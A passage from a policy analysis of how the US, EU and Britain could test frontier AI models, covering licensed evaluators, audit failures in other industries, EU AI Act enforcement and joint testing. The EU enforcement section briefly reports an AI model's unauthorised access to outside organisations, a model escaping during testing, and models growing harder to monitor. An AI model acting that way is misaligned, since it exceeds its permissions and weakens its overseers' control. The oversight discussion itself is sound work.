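| Checks the evaluator | Commerce Department, which can revoke its licence | No licensing body | Government sponsors | Nobody named |
| Status | Bill in the House | Draft that Anthropic plans to revise | Proposal | Voluntary agreement |

### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

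The evaluator scheme in the draft Great American AI Act is now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 after splitting up the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

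The bill has little time left, because any bill that has not become law by January 2027 has to start again. Democrats take control of the House that month, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Trahan is a Democrat, so a new version is plausible.

The evaluators would be independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to audit AI developers or their models. Under the June draft, the American testing centre would have issued the licences. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives that job to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write the rules.

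An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could license an applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. In the second case, the evaluator could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

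Only the largest developers would need a licensed evaluator. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The June draft covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety plan, and the auditor would not need a licence.

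Each of the largest developers would choose its own evaluator. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the evaluator would have to report at least every six months. The under secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings before the government saw them. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

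This timetable isn't tied to launch dates, so a shortage of evaluators would not delay releases. But a model could reach the public months before an evaluator examined it. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, about five frontier models could come out between two reports. The under secretary could order extra assessments after a major change to a model, or to check earlier findings, but private evaluators would do that work too.

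Developers would have to respond to each report in writing within 14 days. Transformer noted that the June draft did not require them to follow their auditors' recommendations. The July bill leaves it to the under secretary to decide, through regulations, when a correction is mandatory.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing evaluators will improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the threat of losing a licence will keep them careful. But the bill protects licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove that the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty for careless work, and the government could impose it only after noticing the carelessness.

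### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring developers to test their models and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the results (Quartz, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the plan to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a release that failed. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, gave the evaluator no power to block a release.

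The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, as under the FRONTIER Act.

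Registration would not test evaluators' competence. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

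To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the evaluator's opinion or the department's. The writer Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator is weak, the department may never have a case to bring.

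Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was considering ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". By 20 October, Anthropic had also agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted, and both federal bills would override such state audit rules. Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators.

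A third bill may follow. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own measure on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Federal research centres as assessors

The government could avoid relying on developers' money by using its own contractors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Universities and non-profit companies run these centres for federal agencies under long-term contracts. The proposal names units of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

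Its main criticism of the present system is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The research centres could provide an outside check. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on the developers they assessed, and they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

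Of the four plans, this one deals best with conflicts of interest and secret tests. But the order covers only cyber abilities and, by the proposal's own account, another layer of review would take extra time and money. The centres also have other government work to do, and the proposal includes no estimate of how many models they could assess in a year.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: safeguards that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

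The signatories later agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are each due to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are due to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will check them against. They have set no date for finishing the first audits.

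The accord has no legal force. As the National Law Review pointed out, it also doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs, what independence means, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm for a narrow review and never releasing the firm's report.

Audit firms are already asking for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. She warns that a firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, and that customers might mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so the rules she wants would bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the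 same industry, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals.

The argument could still be right despite this commercial interest, since an unregulated market may well reward lax auditors, as Bullock also fears. But existing firms gain from any rule that makes it harder for competitors to enter. An expensive accreditation process could exclude small groups of AI specialists while admitting large audit firms that have never tried to break a model's safeguards.

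### Why an audit can miss a dangerous model

An audit of a company's controls examines whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them, while a test of a model examines what the model does. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every planned cyber test, recorded the results and obtained the right signatures, even if the tests were too easy to reveal what the model could do. UK AISI had to let GPT-6.2 Astra attack the institute's hardest simulated network to learn that the model could take it over.

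The difference had serious consequences in European medicine. In the EU, a certifier called a notified body has to approve most higher-risk medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Most notified bodies are private companies. National authorities appoint them, and manufacturers choose and pay the one they use. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the implants or the company's business records. In 2010 the French authorities found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

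The court held that European law had not generally required TÜV Rheinland to examine the devices or make surprise visits, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland could therefore do everything a routine audit required and still miss what was inside the product.

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors to assess controls, which won't necessarily reduce the number of models waiting for a test. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat broader because applicants must name the benchmarks they will use, but its reports mainly cover whether a company's safety plan, management and monitoring are adequate. Under either system, an evaluator's work could replace a government test only if the contract also required the evaluator to run experiments on each new model.

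### What changed pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many polluting plants to have regular environmental audits. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the regulator had to approve them.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the others under the old rules. In the new system:

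- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

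The regulator had already approved the auditors in both groups, so approval alone did not make their reports reliable. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. The main weakness of relying on accreditation for AI is that it determines who may evaluate models but leaves evaluators dependent on their clients.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effects of random assignment, central payment or repeated readings. Smoke is also easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, because anyone with the right instrument can take a second reading. Two skilled teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. In one way, though, AI models are easier to check, because a second team can run the same automated test on an identical copy.

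Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. A handful of companies build most frontier models, and only a few organisations can test them thoroughly. If there were three qualified evaluators, a developer would soon know all of them, and an evaluator might still avoid offending a company it wanted to work for later. Central payment and repeated tests don't need a large market. None of the four American plans combines all three measures, although the research-centre proposal does avoid using developers' money.

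### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates work on a far larger scale. It authorises manufacturers to use their own employees to check whether designs meet federal rules. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegated certification can fail. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87%.

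Boeing made MCAS more powerful that year. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers did not. The FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing and lacked a reliable way to learn when a part that had looked minor became dangerous. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving a model new tools after an evaluator has finished testing it.

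The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, blamed conflicts of interest as well as technical mistakes. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA office that oversaw this work had about 45 staff for about 1,500 Boeing employees, or one for every 33.

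Defenders of delegation can point out that between February 2009 and January 2025, while American manufacturers were using it, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed most of those on board. Delegation doesn't fully explain this record, because aviation also has detailed design rules, accident investigators and decades of data. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

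Independent AI evaluators would have weaker ties to the developer than these Boeing employees had to Boeing. But the FAA's problem was partly a lack of knowledge, and outside evaluators wouldn't solve that unless the developer had to report every important change and the government had people who could understand the reports.

### A backlog of medical certifiers

Europe tightened its rules for notified bodies after the implant scandal, and these bodies then developed a backlog of their own. The new medical device regulation took effect in stages from 2017 and applied fully from May 2021. Every notified body had to be reappointed under stricter standards, and manufacturers had to obtain new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale.

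By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 20,000 certificates from the old rules were still valid, and most were due to expire in May 2024. The Commission expected notified bodies to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by then. Only 36 notified bodies had been appointed under the new rules, more than five years after the regulation became law.

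In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions. It had raised the standard for certifiers, and there were too few of them to certify devices on time. Without the delay, hospitals might have lost devices they needed.

The FRONTIER Act could create a similar problem. Once the under secretary licensed the first organisation with room for a client, the largest developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year. If that organisation could take only one client, five other companies might still be looking for an evaluator when the year ended. Each could be fined up to $1 million a day. The under secretary would then face pressure to license weaker applicants or overlook the deadline.

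### Are there enough evaluators?

Nobody has published a reliable count of people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity and their independence, but the first report might not come until a year after the bill became law.

Specialists who can do this testing seem to be scarce, since private evaluators were already struggling to keep up in 2026. If a specialist leaves the American centre for a licensed evaluator, the total number stays the same, and the government's own queue may get longer.

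Delegation can still make more people available for testing. Private evaluators aren't bound by the American centre's limits on pay, citizenship and place of work. Steady demand would also give them a reason to train new staff. These advantages are smaller in biology and classified cyber work, where specialists are rarer or need security clearances.

Subcontracting could hide a shortage of testing capacity. The FRONTIER Act lets a licensed organisation subcontract specialised work, but the organisation remains fully responsible for it. If three licensed organisations relied on the same biological laboratory, the government would count three evaluators, but their biology tests would all wait in one queue.

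Letting each developer keep its own evaluator also wastes capacity. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each hire one team, tests take three weeks on average, and arrivals and test lengths vary as in the earlier queueing example. At the companies' 2026 release rates, Anthropic's models would wait an average of 3.9 weeks before testing and OpenAI's would wait 1.8 weeks, even though OpenAI's team would be idle more than 60% of the time.

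| Arrangement | Average wait before testing |
|---|---|
| Each developer has its own team | 3.1 weeks |
| Both teams share one queue | 0.9 weeks |

A central office that assigned whichever team was free would therefore shorten the wait and make each evaluator less dependent on one client. But a team that moved between companies would have to learn each one's software and security procedures, and both developers would have to trust it with their secrets.

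### Access on the developer's terms

Private evaluators depend on developers for access to their models, which gives developers influence over even honest evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows what this access allows and how it limits what the public can see. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with research.

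Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

Despite relying on Anthropic for access, METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator with a reputation to protect can therefore deliver bad news. But Anthropic could decline to invite METR back, and one critical report isn't enough to establish how often evaluators soften their findings to keep their access.

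The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this problem by making access a legal duty and giving the under secretary the full report and supporting evidence on request. Evaluators would also have to describe any limits on their access. The public would still get a version redacted to protect trade secrets and national security. The under secretary or an attorney general could challenge a redaction, but the bill doesn't give researchers and journalists that right.

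### What supervision would cost

Strong supervision of private evaluators requires some of the staff that delegation is meant to save. Suppose 20 models a year each need a six-week test by a team of ten. The government would need about 23 full-time employees to do all the testing itself. At the $456,000 per employee implied by IFP's costing, they would cost about $10.5 million a year.

If private evaluators did those tests and the government repeated a fifth of the work, the same share as in Gujarat, it would need about five people for the repeats. With another ten to license the evaluators, read their reports and investigate complaints, the government would need about 15 people and $6.7 million.

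| Models a year | Government staff if it does every test | Government staff if it delegates and repeats a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 40 | 46 | 19 |

The ten supervisors are an assumption, and an office that handled court challenges or classified work would need more. In this comparison, delegation still saves much more when there are many models, because the licensing office doesn't have to double in size when the number of tests doubles. With 20 models a year, the government would save only about a third of its own testing cost, and someone would still have to pay the private evaluators.

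The annual levy on large developers described earlier could pay for both. Developers would pay into a central fund, and the government would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. This would copy the central payment in Gujarat and avoid the incentive to hire a cheap, lenient firm.

Money wouldn't remove the need for expert supervisors. Repeating a difficult cyber or biology test requires people who could have done the original. They also have to keep practising, because a supervisor who last tested a model two years ago may not recognise a weak method today. A government could give private evaluators most of the routine tests, but it would have to keep testing some models in full itself to know whether the others had been tested well.

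## Could common standards and other governments share the load?

A government could have developers test their own models to a common standard and limit its work to checking the results. It could also divide the tests with other governments or accept their existing results. The European Union relies mainly on developers' own tests, while the United States and Britain have tested some models together since 2024.

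### What EU law makes developers test

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as one unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

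Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Advance notice would help American and British testers plan their work, but they have no legal right to it.

The Act gives few details of how to run a test. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds some, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signatories agree to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Their tests must draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and they must normally let qualified outside evaluators test it too. But a developer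 that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one. Under the Code, a shortage of evaluators would weaken the tests rather than delay the release.

Signatories also send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report on each new model, normally by launch. The report covers the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The office does not have to test or approve each model before release.

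The AI Office may test a model itself only when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and hire outside experts to do the testing. The Commission prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues". If those fail, it can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

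### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that those requests concerned copyright and training data, so the figure does not count safety inquiries. The Commission sent a separate set of requests, about safety and security, to developers it did not name.

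Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety requests covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, and what developers do about the evaluators' recommendations. The answers could show whether outside testing under the Code is thorough.

In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office wanted to know about two incidents from the summer, OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while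 its developer is still testing it.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's publicly known enforcement steps by then were all requests for information, and it had not announced a model test of its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released eight frontier models in those four months, and none had to wait for the AI Office. The office can manage with about 40 people working on AI safety because it doesn't try to test each model. But it may learn of a problem only after the model is in use.

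An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for training compute and evaluation results.

A legal right to a model is still worth having. By May 2026, three months before its legal powers began, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. British testers had already examined the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, but under a voluntary agreement that Britain could not enforce. A Commission spokesperson said it would ensure access "if needed" from August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported.

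### What a test standard has to fix

Checking developers' results is much easier if they all test in the same way. A usable standard has to specify at least the tasks, the effort put into elicitation, the tester's access to the model, the contents of the report and the pass mark.

The tasks have to cover each kind of danger separately. UK AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another. The tasks should also match the likely attacker. To test whether a beginner could cause harm, evaluators should use prompts that a beginner would write.

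Elicitation effort includes the number of attempts and the tokens allowed for each. In July 2026, British and American testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed the attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, another team running the same test would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model can't complete the attack. A team would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

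Access means which version of the model testers use, including whether its filters are on, and how they connect to it. The test report has to include these settings, the failed runs and the transcripts, or nobody can tell whether two scores are comparable.

Setting pass marks is the hardest part, because it requires a judgement about acceptable risk as well as a measurement. Someone has to decide whether a model that completes a full network attack in one out of ten attempts is too dangerous to release publicly. In 2024 UK AISI was working towards setting capability thresholds and defining in advance which test results would cross them, though it acknowledged that this was a long-term aim.

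Standards go out of date quickly because the tests do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. By July, four publicly released models with unpublished weights had completed it, as had Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights. If a standard took two years to agree on, about 40 frontier models would be released in that time at 2026's rate.

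One solution is to put the method in the standard and keep the tasks in a separate list that a technical body can replace every few months. For example, the standard could require 30 attempts at three unsolved network attacks without naming the networks.

NIST has published an outline for a draft standard on AI testing, part of a project that began in March 2025 to write standards faster. The internal standards promised under the White House Accord will be common only if the six companies coordinate them.

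### NIST's evaluation platform

NIST has also begun to build shared testing infrastructure. In July, it launched its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs every model on the same hidden data and scores them all the same way. Developers never see the questions, so they can't train on them. NIST publishes the scores but doesn't endorse any product.

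This could help with a backlog, because NIST would build the system once and then run each new test automatically. The long-term aim is a fully automated service with hundreds of tests. But AITE started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. None measures whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon.

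The platform has its own queue, since NIST will test models in order of arrival, "as capacity allows". That is fair to researchers who want a score, but a national security tester would need to be able to move a dangerous model to the front.

### Joint tests by the United States and Britain

The two governments' testing institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. That year they published their first joint pre-release tests, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

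Before OpenAI released o1, both institutes tested it for a limited period on hacking, biology and software development and gave the company their findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". The table compares o1 with the best of the four older models that each institute ran on the same tasks.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
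|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

A government with only the American hacking results might have concluded that o1 was the best model at hacking so far, while one with only the British results might have concluded that it was worse than an older model. The institutes used different challenges, and most of the British ones were private.

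Small samples could also explain part of the gap. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best older model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, so these two models differed on only four. If they were equally good, one or the other would still win all four about one time in eight.

The version of o1 that the testers received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so both institutes adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. NIST warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher on many of the tests.

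Testing together gave OpenAI a broader set of findings, but it probably saved little work because each institute ran its own tests in all three areas. The British institute also withheld its biology findings from the public.

The two bodies were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the network attack it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

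That was fast enough to warn defenders before anyone could download the model, but the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

### How much work sharing could save

Suppose, for illustration, that two governments each have two testing teams and want to cover the same 20 models a year. A full test takes a team six weeks, including one week to set up access. Each government has to spend that week on setup even if it runs only half of the tests on a model.

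| Arrangement | Work for each government | Share of two teams' time |
|---|---|---|
| Each government tests every model in full | 120 weeks | 115% |
| One tests half of the risks in every model, the other tests the rest | 70 weeks | 67% |
| Each fully tests half of the models | 60 weeks | 58% |
| As above, but each also repeats a fifth of the other's tests | 72 weeks | 69% |
| Developers test to a common standard; each government spends a week checking every report and repeats a fifth of the tests | 44 weeks | 42% |

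Any of these divisions would make an impossible workload manageable. Dividing by risk saves less work than dividing by model because both governments have to set up every model, but it lets each government specialise. Britain could build the cyber ranges, for example, while the United States built the biology tests. If they divided by model, a developer might notice that one government was stricter than the other.

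Relying on developers' tests requires the least government work but produces the least independent evidence. The table also leaves out the time governments would spend agreeing on methods and reading each other's reports.

### The international network's exercises

A wider group of governments has been working on common methods since November 2024. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Britain now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

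The network has run three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot for larger ones. American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its ability to stick to a supplied text, and its performance in several languages.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards.

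The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The participants also compared the AI graders with human reviewers and found that the graders' reliability varied with both factors too, so the same answer could pass or fail depending on who graded it. A government that accepted foreign results would need to know how reliable the graders were in its own language.

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants focused on problems with the test methods rather than on ranking the models. The United States was not among the nine participants that UK AISI listed.

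These exercises studied models that were already available, so they have not shortened anyone's queue. They are useful for finding out why results differ, which governments need to know before they can rely on each other's tests. UK AISI says the network has since published a best-practice document.

### What joint review did for cancer drugs

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one government accepts test results produced under another's system. Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, is a more cautious version for cancer drugs. A company submits a drug to several countries at about the same time. The regulators discuss the evidence and share their assessments, but each country makes its own decision.

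FDA staff and their foreign partners published figures for the first year, to June 2020. The partners received applications a median of 0.6 months after the FDA did. Their median time to approval was 4.4 months, almost the same as the FDA's 4.2. Canada's target was 300 days for an ordinary drug review and 180 days for an urgent one, so a 4.4-month review would be about five and a half months faster than the ordinary target and a month and a half faster than the urgent one.

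The target for urgent reviews is the fairer comparison, since many of these drugs treated serious cancers and might have been reviewed quickly anyway. The figures also include only approvals that arrived within the first year, so they leave out slower reviews.

A similar programme for AI would need much shorter delays, because a gap of 0.6 months, or about 18 days, would use up more than half of a 30-day testing window. The drug regulators were also already receiving companies' evidence in a common international format, which AI testers lack.

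No two governments appear to have agreed to accept each other's tests of frontier models. Britain and Canada came closest in October 2026, when they promised to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. They also agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. The promise of recognition covers companies' practices, not the results of model tests.

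### When everyone relies on one tester

If several governments rely on one test, they all share its mistakes. In the earlier screening example, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models missed an average of 0.8 a year. If two testers each had that success rate and their mistakes were unrelated, an average of 0.16 dangerous models a year would be missed by both.

Two testing teams are more likely to make the same mistakes if a common standard has them use the same tasks, prompts and software. A standard should therefore fix enough to make scores comparable but leave each team some time to try its own methods. Different methods helped in the o1 tests, where it took both institutes' results to see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks.

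Foreign aviation authorities had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China, Britain and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The EU's regulator then carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the American regulator. The extra review took time, but European passengers no longer depended on the judgement of the authority that had missed the fault.

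### Secrets and different aims

Some tests are hard to share. The US threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and detailed results from a biology test could help someone make a weapon. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The other six (the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) would need other arrangements or have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

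The risk of theft also grows with each government that receives an unreleased model. If every connection carried a 1% risk of a leak, giving a model to all ten network members would create a risk of almost 10%. It would be safer for one or two governments to test the model and send the others the results and, where possible, the transcripts.

Governments also want to know different things. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks the American centre to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The US and the EU could probably agree on a test of whether a model can break into a network, but not on a test of political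 bias.

### Relying on a partner whose politics may change

The US–UK partnership shows how quickly access can change. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that included staff exchanges and closer work between their testing bodies. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the agreement was non-binding and its start was tied to progress on a separate trade deal. The United States suspended it three months later, after seeking concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Talks restarted in February 2026, but in October *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as only partial.

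The testers' joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not depend on the trade talks, but Kimi K3 was a Chinese model that anyone could use. To test unreleased American models, Britain needed cooperation from the White House as well as the developers, as it found when it lost access for 17 days in September.

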